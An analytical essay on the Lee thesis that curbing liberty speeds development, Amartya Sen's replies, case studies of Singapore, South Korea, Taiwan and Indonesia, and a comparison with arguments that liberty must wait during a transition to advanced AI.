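# The claim that liberty must wait: authoritarian development, Amartya Sen's replies, and the transition to advanced AI

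## The claim that liberty must wait, from Lee Kuan Yew to AI

The Lee thesis is the claim that curbing political and civil liberties helps a poor country develop faster. These liberties are voting, forming opposition parties, free speech and a free press, assembly, and protection from arbitrary arrest. The thesis is named after Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, who continued to defend it after leaving office and cited Singapore's rise to wealth as his main evidence. His best-known critic is Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1998. Sen replied that the evidence does not show that curbing liberty speeds development, that elections and a free press protect people from disasters such as famine, and that liberty is worth having whatever its effect on incomes.

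Some arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) follow the same pattern, with a safe AI transition replacing development as the goal that liberty must wait for. The AI transition is the period in which AI systems come to match and then exceed people at most important work, including AI research. On this reasoning, if that period is dangerous enough, somebody must keep tight control of the technology until it ends, and the public must accept knowing and deciding less in the meantime.

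### Lee's speech in Tokyo

Lee set out his case at length in Tokyo on 20 November 1992. The Soviet bloc had just collapsed, and the United States and its allies were urging other countries to adopt democracy. Japan, by then the largest donor of development aid, had made democracy and human rights one of its criteria for giving aid. Lee's hosts wanted to know whether democracy is valid everywhere. In *Democracy and Human Rights for the World*, Lee (1992) answered that "a country must first have economic development, then democracy may follow".

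Lee argued first from history. Britain and the United States have the longest unbroken records of democratic government, and both came to universal suffrage late. In Britain, the hereditary House of Lords could veto bills from the elected House of Commons until 1911, women got the vote on the same terms as men only in 1928, and university graduates and business owners kept an extra vote until 1948. American women gained the vote in 1920, but the literacy tests and similar devices that kept black citizens from voting were not suspended until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Lee therefore dated full democracy to 1948 in Britain and 1965 in the United States, when both had long been rich and had educated populations. He thought it absurd to expect former colonies to achieve at independence what had taken Britain, America and France 200 years.

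The dates show that wealth came before universal suffrage in Britain and America, but not whether the delay helped. Lee himself said only that earlier suffrage might well have slowed progress. For most of that time, both countries had a narrow electorate but also competing parties and newspapers that attacked the government. Their history is therefore a precedent for restricting the vote, but a poor one for restricting the press or the opposition. Lee did recommend restricting the vote in developing countries, with property and educational qualifications in the towns and village headmen or chiefs as representatives in the countryside.

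Lee had a stronger argument about what elections do in very unequal societies. In the Philippines and Pakistan, he said, most voters are peasants, and landlords control both their livelihoods and their votes. Most of the legislators these voters elect are landlords, who have blocked land reform and kept peasants' children out of school because they prefer them "uneducated but loyal". Lee argued that democracy needs a secure middle class, independent associations between the family and the state, and a habit of disagreeing without violence, all of which poor countries lack. Without these, he thought, it produces corrupt and unstable governments, which cannot supply the discipline that development requires. At a business conference in Manila in the same year, he told his audience more bluntly that a country needs "discipline more than democracy". *We need a strong state, not a strongman (2)*,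 a column in the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer, describes the remark as still popular with defenders of authoritarian rule.

Lee told the Tokyo audience that the real objective is good government, and that democracy and human rights are worthwhile ideas that may or may not produce it. By good government he meant honest and effective rulers, food, housing, work and health care for the people, order under the rule of law, steadily better schools, and as much personal freedom as is compatible with the freedom of others. He asked donors to judge countries by these results and pay less attention to the form of their institutions. His example was Thailand, where crowds in Bangkok had risen in May 1992 against an unelected general and then accepted an unelected civilian, Anand Panyarachun, because they thought him honest. (Sen counts Thailand among the Asian countries whose people have struggled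 for democratic freedom.) Lee was more hopeful about human rights than about elections. He expected governments to treat prisoners and critics more humanely, gradually, as trade and satellite television opened their countries to outside view.

The speech mixes two claims. The first is that democracy needs development, because it works badly where most people are poor and illiterate. The second is that development needs discipline, which a freer system would fail to provide. The first could be true even if the second is false, since a poor country's democracy might be corrupt and quarrelsome while its economy does no worse than it would have under a strong ruler. Only the second claim is the Lee thesis, but the historical argument and most of Lee's Asian examples are mainly relevant to the first.

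### The Asian values debate

In the same speech, Lee also made a cultural argument. Singapore's police may demand a urine test from anyone who behaves suspiciously, and anyone who tests positive for drugs must undergo treatment. American courts would strike down such a law as an invasion of privacy, but Lee said "Asian values" made it possible in Singapore. He meant that Asian societies rank order and community above individual liberty, a claim that became famous under that name in the 1990s. Because this argument doesn't depend on a country being poor, it could justify delaying liberty even after economic development has removed the economic reasons for discipline.

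Lande (1998), in *The Asian Values Debate*, traces the controversy to Lee's claim that Western ideas of human rights and democracy are only the ideas of Westerners. It reached world politics in 1993, when Asian governments met in Bangkok to agree a position before the United Nations World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. George Weigel, an American Catholic writer, argued in *Not Decadent Beyond Repair* (1994) that a "Singapore School" of Lee and two diplomats, Bilahari Kausikan and Kishore Mahbubani, had shaped the result, and that the governments had rejected the universality of civil and political rights. The *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), usually known as the Bangkok Declaration, is milder than Weigel's account suggests. In it, the governments affirmed that human rights are universal, asked others to bear in mind regional particularities and differences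 of history, culture and religion, and objected to donors making aid conditional on human rights.

Singapore's spokesmen used both cultural and economic arguments. Wong Kan Seng, the foreign minister, told the Vienna conference on 16 June that the extent of civil rights varies with each people's historical experience, and that the core of truly universal rights (he named protection from murder and torture, and recognition as a person before the law) is smaller than many pretend. In the same speech, which the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies reprinted in *Singapore and International Law* (1993), he also argued that putting too much stress on the individual's rights over the community's early in a country's development will hold back progress. Mahbubani (1993), speaking for himself rather than his government in *An Asian Perspective on Human Rights and Freedom of the Press*, argued that there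 are "no short cuts" and that a society must succeed economically before it can have the freedoms of rich countries. He also denied that there is a unified Asian view of human rights, which is awkward for the cultural argument but does not weaken the economic one.

Many Asians rejected both. Days before the governments met in Bangkok, about 240 delegates from more than 110 non-governmental organisations across Asia and the Pacific gathered there and called for a detailed human rights programme to start at once, as the Asian Cultural Forum on Development (1993) reported to the United Nations. Kim Dae-jung, the South Korean dissident and later president, published a reply to Lee in 1994. A charter that Asian human rights groups issued a few years later, *Our Common Humanity* (1998), dismissed Asian values as a "thin disguise" for authoritarianism. The Vienna conference took something from each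 side. The *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993) has the Bangkok wording about regional particularities, but it adds that every state must protect all human rights whatever its political or cultural system, and that no state may cite a lack of development to justify curtailing them. That last rule bars governments from using the economic claim as an excuse, but it doesn't settle the factual question of whether curbs on liberty speed growth.

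Sen (1997), in *Human Rights and Asian Values*, answered the cultural claim by denying that Asia, home to about 60 per cent of humanity, has one set of values for a government to defend. Even within Japan, many people practise both Shinto and Buddhism, so Sen's almanac listed 112 million Shintoists and 93 million Buddhists in a population of 124 million. The Asian classics do not consistently favour obedience either. Confucius told a disciple who asked how to serve a prince to speak the truth even if it gave offence. He also saw integrity in a son who covers up for a father who has stolen a sheep, which sets loyalty to the family against obedience to the state. In India, the emperor Ashoka put up stone inscriptions in the third century BC that urged respect for every sect, and the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed freedom of religion in the 1590s, while the Inquisition was at work in Europe.

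Sen accepted that none of these men was a democrat, but argued that nobody anywhere held the modern idea of equal political liberty before the Enlightenment. A fair comparison therefore has to look for its components, such as tolerance or the value of personal freedom. These appear in ancient India as well as in Greece and Rome, and Plato and St Augustine valued order, as Confucius did. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, added that a value can be universal without everyone's consent, provided that people anywhere may have reason to hold it. He also cited India, where a government suspended civil liberties in the mid-1970s and then called an election largely on that issue. One of the poorest electorates in the world rejected the suspension. This vote is better evidence than the example of the emperors, because old texts can refute the claim that Asian tradition has no room for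 liberty, as Sen used them to do, but are a weak guide to what people in Singapore or China wanted in 1993.

### Sen's replies to the economic claim

Against the economic claim Sen had five replies.

1. The evidence for it is selective. Its supporters cite South Korea, Singapore and China after its market reforms, and pass over Botswana, a democracy with one of the best growth records in the world. Studies that compare many countries, Sen wrote, give no real support to the idea of a general conflict between political rights and growth.
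2. The policies behind East Asia's growth are compatible with democracy. Economists broadly agree on what they were: openness to competition, use of world markets, public incentives for investment and exports, mass schooling, and land reform. Sen saw no reason to think that any of them needed an authoritarian government to push it through.
3. Democracy has a protective role, Sen's term for the way elections, opposition and a free press push governments to prevent or relieve disasters. A government that has to face voters and newspapers cannot easily ignore people who are starving, and this was his explanation for the absence of major famines in independent democracies with a relatively free press. In good years few people notice that the protection is missing.
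4. Democracy has a constructive role: open discussion helps a society work out what its needs and priorities are. Even "economic needs" depend on it, because people have to learn from one another which hardships are preventable. Sen's example was family size in the Indian state of Kerala, where literacy and public debate had brought the fertility rate down to 1.7 children per woman, below China's 1.9, with no coercion.
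5. Liberty matters in itself. To shut people out of political life is to deprive them of something important, even if they eat well and nobody is poorer for it.

The second reply leaves Lee and Sen agreeing on many of the policies needed for growth but disagreeing about which governments will carry them out. Sen lists land reform and schooling among the causes of East Asia's growth, and Lee accused the elected landlords of Pakistan and the Philippines of blocking both. A democracy could adopt these policies, but one full of landlords may not. Its failure to do so wouldn't show that a strong ruler would do better, since strong rulers also have landlord allies.

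Sen's fifth reply would be much harder to defend without the first. He thought it very plausible, on the studies he knew, that there is no clear relation between democracy and growth in either direction. If so, the value of liberty decides the matter, because a government that curbs it gives up something important for no reliable gain. But if curbs on the press reliably doubled a poor country's rate of growth, someone who cares about both liberty and hunger would have to weigh one against the other, and Sen's essay has no formula for doing so.

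### Four premises, for development and for AI

The argument that liberty must wait has four premises. The urgency premise is that the goal is important enough to justify curbs on liberty. The effectiveness premise is that the curbs will achieve the goal and that no freer arrangement would do as well. The motive premise is that the people who gain power from the curbs will use it for the goal and not for themselves. The return premise is that the liberties will be restored once the goal is reached, because "wait" implies that the curbs are temporary. Each premise has a counterpart for AI.

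| Premise | Development | AI transition |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Mass poverty is so terrible that a government may curb liberty in order to end it sooner. | A transition that goes wrong could kill or permanently subjugate much of humanity, so preventing that may justify limits on liberty. |
| Effectiveness | Discipline from above brings faster development, and no freer system would do as well. | Secrecy, central control or monitoring makes a catastrophe less likely, and no more open arrangement would do as well. |
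| Motive | Rulers use their extra power to develop the country, and not to enrich or entrench themselves. | The officials or executives in control use it for safety, and not for power, profit or national advantage. |
| Return | Once the country is rich, its people can and will have their liberties. | Once the danger has passed, those in control can and will give up their special powers. |

Hardly anyone in the AI field says outright that citizens should lose the vote, or newspapers their freedom, until AI is safe. The argument that liberty must wait usually appears as a proposal that, until the danger has passed, the details of the most capable models should stay secret, one government project should replace the competing companies, or an inspectorate should monitor every large collection of AI chips. Some people who make such proposals fear that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds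 the best human performance in nearly every field, will escape human control. Others fear that terrorists or a hostile state will get hold of it. Many of the proposed measures are ordinary regulation, and licensing a dangerous AI system is no more an attack on liberty than licensing a nuclear reactor. The comparison with Lee applies when a measure reduces what the public can find out, discuss or decide about the transition to advanced AI. Frontier AI developers, the companies or state bodies that train the most capable models of their time, are then in something like the position of Lee's disciplined government, except that their decisions also bind people in countries that have no say over them.

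Lee and his colleagues argued hardest for urgency. Wong said that poverty makes a mockery of civil liberties, and that only those who have forgotten hunger would tell the hungry to be free before they eat. Mahbubani compared poor countries to an overcrowded, leaking boat full of sick and hungry passengers. Well-fed onlookers on the bank climb aboard to intervene whenever the captain flogs someone, but send the passengers back to the boat when they try to swim ashore. The analogy is effective against Western complacency, but it assumes the motive premise, that the captain is steering for safety.

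The Singaporeans had little to offer on rulers' motives beyond good character. Lee wanted leaders who see themselves as trustees for their people and complained that many African presidents served only their own tribe, but he named no way to get the first kind rather than the second. Both he and Mahbubani defended Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, who had dissolved Congress in 1992 to clean up what Lee saw as a corrupt system. Mahbubani called this a temporary retreat from parliamentary rule. Fujimori stayed in power until 2000, when he fled to Japan during a corruption scandal, and a Peruvian court later convicted him over killings by an army death squad. One misjudgment does not refute the premise, but two experienced judges of governments both made it, at a time when Fujimori was popular and his stated purpose was honest government.

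Even those who argued that liberty must wait gave the return premise less support than one would expect. Lee said that democracy "may" follow development. Wong expected a developed country to have a looser and more complex political system, but warned that nothing in the facts guarantees it will be a democracy. Mahbubani was the most confident, because Taiwan and South Korea had by then opened up after decades of authoritarian growth. One mechanism that could explain such cases is that growth produces educated and economically secure people, who then have the means to demand a say. Lee described half of this mechanism when he listed what democracy requires. It is hard to name an equivalent for AI. A government or company whose machines can do most important work depends less on the cooperation of educated people than any ruler before it, so the public might end the transition with less bargaining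 power than it had at the start.

Sen's five replies address some of these premises more than others. The first two challenge effectiveness. The protective role bears on both effectiveness and motive, since elections and newspapers give even a selfish ruler a reason to act well. The constructive role bears on urgency, because it raises the questions of who decided that this goal outranks the others and whether anyone was free to disagree, and the value of liberty in itself increases the loss that any goal has to justify. None of the five addresses return, and Sen had little need of such a reply because he denied that the waiting should begin.

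### Rawls's concession

Liberals have accepted a form of the claim too. The American philosopher John Rawls gave equal basic liberties priority over economic gains, but allowed that priority to lapse where social conditions make it impossible to establish the liberties effectively. Even then, Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, permits a society to limit them only as far as necessary to prepare for a time when the limits are no longer justified and everyone can enjoy the liberties in full. His position thus includes strict forms of both the effectiveness premise and the return premise. It is also narrower than Lee's claim in how it treats growth, which Rawls values only as a means to the conditions in which people can be free. Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, says that no society may deny a group its political liberties because the group might use them to block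 policies needed for growth. He adds that the level of wealth at which priority takes hold "need not be especially high", and many of the countries Lee had in mind might already have reached it. An argument about AI can come closer to satisfying Rawls than Lee's did. If the danger is a catastrophe that would end liberty for everyone, then a restriction that averts it is for the sake of liberty, which is the only kind Rawls accepts. Its defenders would still have to show that nothing milder would work and that the restriction leads to its own end.

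## Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Indonesia

The Lee thesis rests on a few East Asian countries that grew fast while their governments jailed or silenced opponents, and its defenders usually begin with Singapore. At independence in 1965, Singapore's output per head was about US$500 at the prices of the time, level with Mexico and South Africa, and unemployment was close to 9 per cent. Fifty years later, output per head was about $56,000 and the country had caught up with Germany and the United States, according to *An economic history of Singapore* by Ravi Menon (2015), the head of its central bank. At 2010 prices, output per head rose sixteenfold, from about $4,200 in 1965 to $67,700 in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for Singapore*. These figures overstate what Singaporeans earn, because much of the output goes to foreigners. *A Tale of Two Cities*, by the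 economist Alwyn Young (1992), put the share of foreign residents and companies at 35.9 per cent in 1990. Even after subtracting a third, few countries have grown so much in two generations.

### Growth policies and political curbs

Menon traced the growth to Singapore's decisions to produce for export instead of protecting home industries and to court multinational companies, both of which went against the economic advice of the 1960s. The government built industrial estates, taught technical skills, kept its budgets sound and rewrote the labour laws. By 1984 it required employees and employers each to pay 25 per cent of wages into the Central Provident Fund, a savings scheme that lent nearly all its money to the government. The state owned an airline, a shipping line and dozens of factories, and housed more than 70 per cent of the population. Young found that investment rose from 9 per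 cent of GDP in 1960 to 43 per cent in 1984.

The political curbs began before independence. In Operation Coldstore, on the night of 2 February 1963, police arrested 113 alleged communists and held them without trial. One was Lim Chin Siong, a trade unionist and gifted speaker. He had broken with Lee's People's Action Party (PAP) in 1961 and taken most of its organisers into a new party, Barisan Sosialis. The arrests destroyed Lim's political network, as Palladium's *The True Story of Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore* recounts. Historians still dispute whether Lim was a communist or meant to use violence.

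Chia Thye Poh, a Barisan member of parliament, joined demonstrations and strikes in 1966 and spent the next 23 years in detention without trial. The Internal Security Act allows the government to detain anyone it considers a threat to the country's security or economic life, under two-year orders that it can renew without limit. After his release, Chia had to live on a small resort island for three years. He could not speak publicly or join an association without permission until November 1998. Amnesty International's *Restrictions on Singapore's Longest-Serving Political Prisoner Lifted* (1998) called the end of the restrictions more than thirty years overdue.

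In 1987 the government used the same law against a group of Catholic social workers, whom it accused of a Marxist conspiracy. The Court of Appeal ruled against the detentions, but the police re-arrested the detainees as soon as they were released. Parliament then amended the constitution so that judges could no longer review the grounds for detention orders.

Other curbs were less drastic. Newspapers need a government licence, which they must renew every year. Since 1974 newspaper companies have also had to issue management shares. These carry extra votes on hiring and firing, and only people the government approves may hold them. PAP leaders sued their critics for libel, often successfully. J. B. Jeyaretnam, who in 1981 became the first opposition politician in over fifteen years to sit in parliament, faced a series of these suits. Lawyers' Rights Watch Canada's *J. B. Jeyaretnam* describes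 one in which the prime minister won S$100,000 over a remark in the 1997 election campaign. In 2001 Jeyaretnam lost his seat because unpaid damages from another case had left him bankrupt, and bankrupts may not sit in parliament.

### Did the policies need the curbs?

Breaking up the left-wing unions plausibly helped attract foreign factories. A 1968 law let managers decide on recruitment, promotion and dismissal without negotiating, and sent all disputes to compulsory arbitration. Singapore lost about 40,000 working days a year to strikes in the mid-1960s, but from 1978 to 1990 it lost none except in two years. Foreign investment in manufacturing rose from S$73 million a year in 1966–67 to S$708 million in 1972. Lim's unions would surely have fought the labour law, and perhaps the savings scheme. But Britain had just announced that it would close military bases that supported up to a fifth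 of the economy, and in such an emergency an elected government with a real opposition might also have persuaded workers to accept sacrifices.

How the libel suits and press licences helped growth is much less clear. The government argues that its success rests on clean administration, so its leaders cannot let false accusations of corruption stand. Singapore's Ministry of Law, in its *Response to IBA Human Rights Institute's Report* (2008), also called it absurd to suggest that judges whom everyone trusts in commercial cases turn compliant when a minister sues. But a government can keep its officials honest without bankrupting those who accuse them, and elsewhere hostile newspapers are one of the main checks on corruption. The timing also fits the Lee thesis poorly, because output per head was already four and a half times its level at independence when the police detained the social workers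 in 1987.

Hong Kong provides the best test of whether Singapore's methods were necessary. Both cities were British colonies that lived by trade, with a fairly efficient administration, a mostly Chinese immigrant population and almost no farming interests. Their economic policies were very different. Hong Kong's government did not force people to save, as Singapore's did, and for most of the period it left industry alone. Yet Young reported that output per head grew by 6.09 per cent a year in Hong Kong and 6.03 per cent in Singapore between 1960 and 1985. GDP per head was still about the same in 1987, at about $19,000 in each city, when Singapore's figures are compared with the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for Hong Kong SAR, China*.

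Hong Kong grew about as fast as Singapore while investing only about 20 per cent of its GDP. Young also estimated total factor productivity, the part of growth not explained by extra capital or by more or better-educated workers. It accounted for a substantial part of growth in Hong Kong and almost none in Singapore. Other economists have disputed these estimates, but the investment figures alone suggest that Singaporeans gave up far more consumption than Hong Kong's people did for about the same growth.

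A defender of Lee can reply that Singapore had a worse start. In 1966, 55 per cent of its working population had no schooling, compared with 19 per cent in Hong Kong. Hong Kong had also taken in refugees from mainland China, including Shanghai industrialists with their foremen and technicians. In a passage from his memoirs reproduced in Bet On It's *Hong Kong*, Lee pointed out that Singapore had no such influx. He also admired how hard people in Hong Kong worked with little or no safety net. On this view, Singapore needed discipline to make up for the skills and habits it lacked. That is possible, but it makes the case for discipline depend on what a country starts with, and more schooling would have been another remedy.

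Hong Kong wasn't a democracy either. London appointed the colony's governors, and for most of the period they did not tolerate a free press. In *Political Censorship in British Hong Kong*, a review of a book by the legal historian Michael Ng, Chi-kwan Mark (2023) lists a six-month suspension of a leading left-wing newspaper in 1952, the closure of communist schools, mass arrests under emergency powers in 1967, and secret monitoring of broadcasters and students in the 1970s. Mark also notes that no Hong Kong statute explicitly protected freedom of expression until 1991. The comparison with Singapore therefore counts against the need for forced saving and heavy state direction, but it can't show how either city would have done with free elections.

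The later figures are more favourable to the Lee thesis. From 1991 to 2019, Hong Kong had a bill of rights and a freer press than Singapore, but its output per head doubled while Singapore's rose by a factor of two and a half. Hong Kong also lost most of its factories to the mainland in those years and passed from British to Chinese rule, so the gap is weak evidence about liberty. Still, anyone who cites the years before 1987 against the Lee thesis should also mention the later growth.

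The features the two cities shared may explain more than their differences do. A port city on a major shipping route, with no poor countryside, has an easier task than a large agricultural country. Palladium's essay stresses size, arguing that a planner can know a city well enough to plan it, but that errors pile up in a big country. Lee's attempt to export his methods gives this some support. In 1994 Singapore and China agreed to build an industrial park at Suzhou, near Shanghai, with a target of $20 billion in investment and 600,000 residents. By 1999 it had $754 million and 5,000 residents, and in 2001 Singapore cut its stake from 65 to 35 per cent. The park prospered later, under Chinese control. A lack of political discipline can hardly explain the bad years, since China's government was stricter than Singapore's.

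### The argument about commitment to investors

The best case for Lee starts from a problem that every poor country faces, and it depends little on Asian culture or Singapore's particular laws. Once a company has built a factory, it can't easily move it, so the government can raise the company's taxes, demand bribes or favour a competitor owned by a minister's relative. Companies that expect this don't build factories there. Rich democracies reassure them with independent courts and a long record of keeping promises, but a new democracy has neither. Its government may be sincere but lose the next election, and many of its legislators may get their income from protected industries or large estates.

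A ruler who expects to stay in power for decades, and whose position depends on growth, has his own reasons not to ruin investors. He can also refuse favours to people whose support an elected politician would need. Park Chung-hee, the general who seized power in South Korea in 1961, arrested leading businessmen for illegal profiteering, then let them off in return for building the industries he wanted. His government gave firms cheap credit but expected them to export, so continued support depended on selling to foreign customers, who had no reason to favour them. In many poor countries, similar subsidies only enriched the firms that received them. South Korean exports rose from 0.7 per cent of GDP in 1959 to almost 10 per cent ten years later.

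Ronald Gilson and Curtis Milhaupt, two American law professors, made an argument of this kind in 2011, using South Korea under Park, Chile under Augusto Pinochet and China under Deng Xiaoping as examples. According to a summary of The New York Times' *He Made His Country Rich, but Something Has Gone Wrong With the System* (2023), Gilson concluded that established democracies do better than autocracies overall, but that the handful of autocrats who cared more about growth than about enriching themselves have outperformed new democracies.

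Land reform gives the argument partial support. Taiwan's rulers, the Nationalists, had fled the mainland in 1949 and owed nothing to the island's landlords. They redistributed the landlords' land to tenants, which an assembly of Taiwanese notables probably would not have done. In South Korea, however, an elected assembly passed the land reform law in 1949, under pressure from tenants and from the example of the communist North. Singapore had no rural landlords to defeat, but its government took a great deal of urban land from private owners at less than the market price.

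Sen's point that East Asia's growth policies are compatible with democracy doesn't fully answer the argument about commitment. According to that argument, a democracy can adopt the right policies, but investors probably won't believe that a weak one will stick to them. A better reply starts from Gilson's word "handful". A country that gives up elections in the hope of getting a ruler like Park may get one like Mobutu, under whom income per head in Zaire fell by 2.2 per cent a year between 1965 and 1990. In Libya, another dictatorship, it fell by 3.0 per cent a year, according to a table in List-Jensen's *Economic Development and Authoritarianism* (2008). The same table counts Singapore as a democracy, which shows how much these comparisons depend on who classifies the countries. The argument about commitment explains why a growth-minded autocrat can succeed, but it gives citizens no way to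 pick one or to remove him if he changes.

Park's admirers tend to omit that the elected government he overthrew, after less than a year in office, had already devalued the currency, which made exports cheaper, and drafted a five-year plan. Nobody knows whether it could have carried the plan out. A promise that depends on one man also ends when he dies. Park's intelligence chief killed him in 1979, and the economy shrank the following year.

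### How South Korea and Taiwan became democracies

The best evidence for the return premise, that people will get their liberties once the country is rich, comes from South Korea and Taiwan. Modernisation theory, which List-Jensen traces to the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset in 1959, holds that growth produces people with the means to demand a say. In a later version by Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber and John Stephens, rising income matters less in itself than the shift in power from landlords to the middle and working classes. In this version, growth makes democracy more likely, but people still have to fight for it.

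In January 1987, South Korean police tortured a student to death and tried to hide it. In April the president, Chun Doo-hwan, a former general, broke off talks on letting the public elect his successor. In June, office workers joined students in huge street protests. Chun prepared to send in the army but decided against it. The United States, which had troops in the country and guaranteed its defence, had warned him against martial law, and Seoul was due to host the Olympic Games the next year. On 29 June his chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, accepted direct presidential elections.

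Protest was the main cause of the concession, because without it there would have been nothing to concede. American pressure and the coming Olympics made it riskier for the government to shoot protesters. The wave of strikes, with more than 3,000 labour disputes, came only after Roh's declaration, so it cannot have caused the concession. It did make it harder for the government to back out, and it won workers higher pay and new unions. The rulers had a choice, though they made it under duress, and they could reasonably hope to win a free vote. Roh won in December with about 37 per cent of the vote because the two main opposition candidates split 55 per cent.

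Taiwan's rulers had more control over events. Chiang Ching-kuo, the president, had run the secret police under his father, Chiang Kai-shek. In September 1986 opponents founded a party in defiance of martial law, and he chose not to arrest them. In July 1987 he lifted martial law after 38 years. Pressure had been building at home since the late 1970s, and there was pressure from abroad too. The United States had broken off diplomatic relations in 1979, which left Taiwan dependent on goodwill in Congress, and in 1984 gangsters working for Taiwanese military intelligence murdered a critic of the Chiang family in California. Strikes played little part. Chiang died in January 1988, and it took student protests in 1990 and a reform-minded successor before voters could elect the whole legislature in 1992 and the president in 1996. Of the two transitions, Taiwan's is closer to what the return premise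 describes, because its ruler relaxed his control while he could still have kept it, though this depended on the judgement of one old man in poor health.

### Why Singapore did not follow

Singapore in 1987 was richer per head than either South Korea or Taiwan, so a lack of wealth can't explain why it didn't open too. It had a prosperous middle class, but the arrests of the 1960s had removed the organisations that might have led a challenge. Most families lived in government-built flats and had their savings in a government fund, so they had a good deal to lose. Foreign pressure was also weak. Human Rights Watch complained that George H. W. Bush's administration had not spoken up about the detentions, even though 26 members of Congress had asked Vice President Dan Quayle to raise human rights on a visit to the island.

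The PAP has never set an end date for its curbs, and its justification for them doesn't require one, because it doesn't present them as an emergency measure for a poor country. In 2008, when Singapore was among the richest places in the world, the Ministry of Law wrote that every society must find its own balance between rights and responsibilities, and added, "So far we have not done badly." A small state with large neighbours can always point to some danger, and a party that keeps winning elections can say that the voters agree. In May 2025 the PAP won 87 of 97 seats (Human Rights Watch, *World Report 2026*, 2026) with about two thirds of the vote.

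Those votes are evidence that many Singaporeans approve of their government, although the curbs make it impossible to tell how many would if the opposition and the press were free. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), the American organisation's annual survey of political rights and civil liberties, gives the country 48 out of 100 and rates it "partly free". There has been some loosening, and opposition parties now hold several seats after years of holding none. But sixty years of growth have not brought Singaporeans the political freedom that South Koreans gained after about twenty-five. Chia's detention orders followed the same pattern on a small scale, since each had an expiry date but the government kept renewing them.

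### Kim Dae-jung's reply to Lee

Kim Dae-jung, whom South Korea's military governments had kidnapped, imprisoned and sentenced to death, was one of the losing candidates in the country's 1987 election. In 1994 Lee told the American journal Foreign Affairs that the West should not force its system on societies where it would not work. Kim replied in the same journal a few months later with *Is Culture Destiny?* (Kim, 1994), which disputed Lee's picture of an Asia where families look after themselves and governments stay out of the way. Kim pointed out that South Korean households had to attend monthly neighbourhood meetings to hear government directives, and that Singapore regulated chewing gum, spitting and litter. He called Lee's Singapore a near-totalitarian police state and saw no reason why Lee should need one if Asian families kept society in order by themselves.

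Kim then looked for democratic ideas in Asia's past. The Chinese philosopher Mencius had taught, almost two thousand years before John Locke, that the people may overthrow a king who governs badly. China and Korea had chosen officials by examination while European lords still inherited their posts. Both countries also had boards of censors whose duty was to rebuke the ruler. Kim admitted that Europe developed elections first. But Singapore had adopted the free market, also a Western import, and nobody there thought it unsuited to Asians.

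Like Sen's examples of Ashoka and Akbar, this history is not evidence about which system brings faster growth. Kim predicted that Asian countries would have to democratise to stay competitive, because an economy based on information needs free information, but Singapore has since proved him wrong. It moved into finance, electronics and research, and its output per head more than doubled in the thirty years after he wrote, with little change in its politics. Kim's stronger argument was about consent. He argued that a policy that hurts people works better when they have debated it first, and three years later he had to test this himself as president.

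### The financial crisis of 1997–98

In July 1997 the Thai currency collapsed, and the panic spread to Indonesia, South Korea and much of the region. Sen thought the crisis showed two harms of governing without democracy. Before the crash, the public had no chance to examine the financial arrangements that companies and banks were making, which he blamed on the lack of an effective democratic forum. Afterwards, nobody in power in Indonesia had to listen to the people who had lost their livelihoods. He wrote that even after decades of growth, a 10 per cent fall in output can ruin millions of people if the weakest have to bear most of it. Indonesia's output fell by about 13 per cent in 1998.

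Indonesia fits both parts of Sen's account. Under President Suharto, another general, income per head grew by 4.5 per cent a year from 1965 to 1990, which made the country a respectable example for the Lee thesis. Banks lent freely to his children and friends, and journalists who looked too closely at the government risked having their magazine shut down, as happened to the weekly Tempo in 1994. Investors relied on Suharto himself to protect their money, so the currency fell further when word spread in December 1997 that the 76-year-old president was ill. In March 1998 an assembly full of his appointees gave him another term. Prices soared, riots in May killed more than a thousand people, and he resigned that month. Free elections followed in 1999. Indonesians therefore got their liberties when growth failed, although the return premise was that successful growth would bring them.

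South Korea is a problem for Sen's explanation of how the crisis began. It had held free elections for ten years and had a combative press, yet its output fell by about 5 per cent in 1998. Thailand, where the panic started, had elected governments too. Voters and journalists in both countries failed to find out in time how much short-term foreign debt the banks and companies had run up. Sen's defenders can say that South Korea inherited its lending habits from Park, whose officials steered bank loans to favoured conglomerates without public scrutiny. That is partly right, but the habits had survived a decade of democracy. Hidden debt is also harder for the press to detect than famine, because any reporter who visits hungry people can see them, while a bad loan has no obvious victims until it fails.

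Sen's account of what happened next has better support. In December 1997, in the middle of the crisis, South Koreans elected Kim, the first opposition leader to win the presidency. Chon Shi-yong, who covered his administration for The Korea Herald, recalled that Kim and his aides were fond of mentioning his reply to Lee. Kim brought unions and employers into a joint commission with the government. The unions accepted a law that made layoffs easier, and in return the government widened unemployment insurance and allowed teachers to unionise. Many workers still suffered badly, and South Korea had more money to help them than Indonesia did. But workers' representatives helped decide how to share the losses, and the government survived.

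Singapore came through the crisis well without any such bargaining between rivals. Its output per head fell by 5.5 per cent in 1998 and had passed its old level by 2000. The government was honest and competent, and it had large reserves. A capable authoritarian government can therefore protect its people in a crisis, which Sen never denied. His argument concerned people whose rulers are less able or willing to do so, as Suharto was.

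### Who invokes Singapore today

Singapore's most important admirers have been in China. The political scientists Stephan Ortmann and Mark Thompson (2016) reported that when Lee died in 2015, media in China and abroad ran many stories about the Communist Party's interest in a "Singapore model" that combines good governance with authoritarian rule. Palladium adds President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, who models himself on Lee, and executives at Netflix, who study Lee's life in a leadership course. The Party wants to learn how to stay in power while fighting corruption, whereas a company is interested in how a founder builds an organisation.

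A few writers around the technology industry go further and use Singapore to argue against democracy. Curtis Yarvin, an American software developer and blogger, wants states to operate like companies, under a chief executive with a monarch's powers. He praises Singapore as an "effectively family-owned" state that serves its citizens very well without meaningful democracy. The philosopher Nick Land has called Lee an "autocratic enabler of freedom". The quotations come from a critical essay that a Singaporean published in UnHerd in 2025. It is unclear how far such ideas have spread in the industry. *America's Two Singaporean Futures Under President Trump* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, mentions interest in Lee among "tech bros", but its author knew of no direct link from Lee's thinking to that of Elon Musk, who was then preparing to cut the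 US government's staff and spending. The post instead recommends Singapore's openness to new technology, which a country can copy without imprisoning people.

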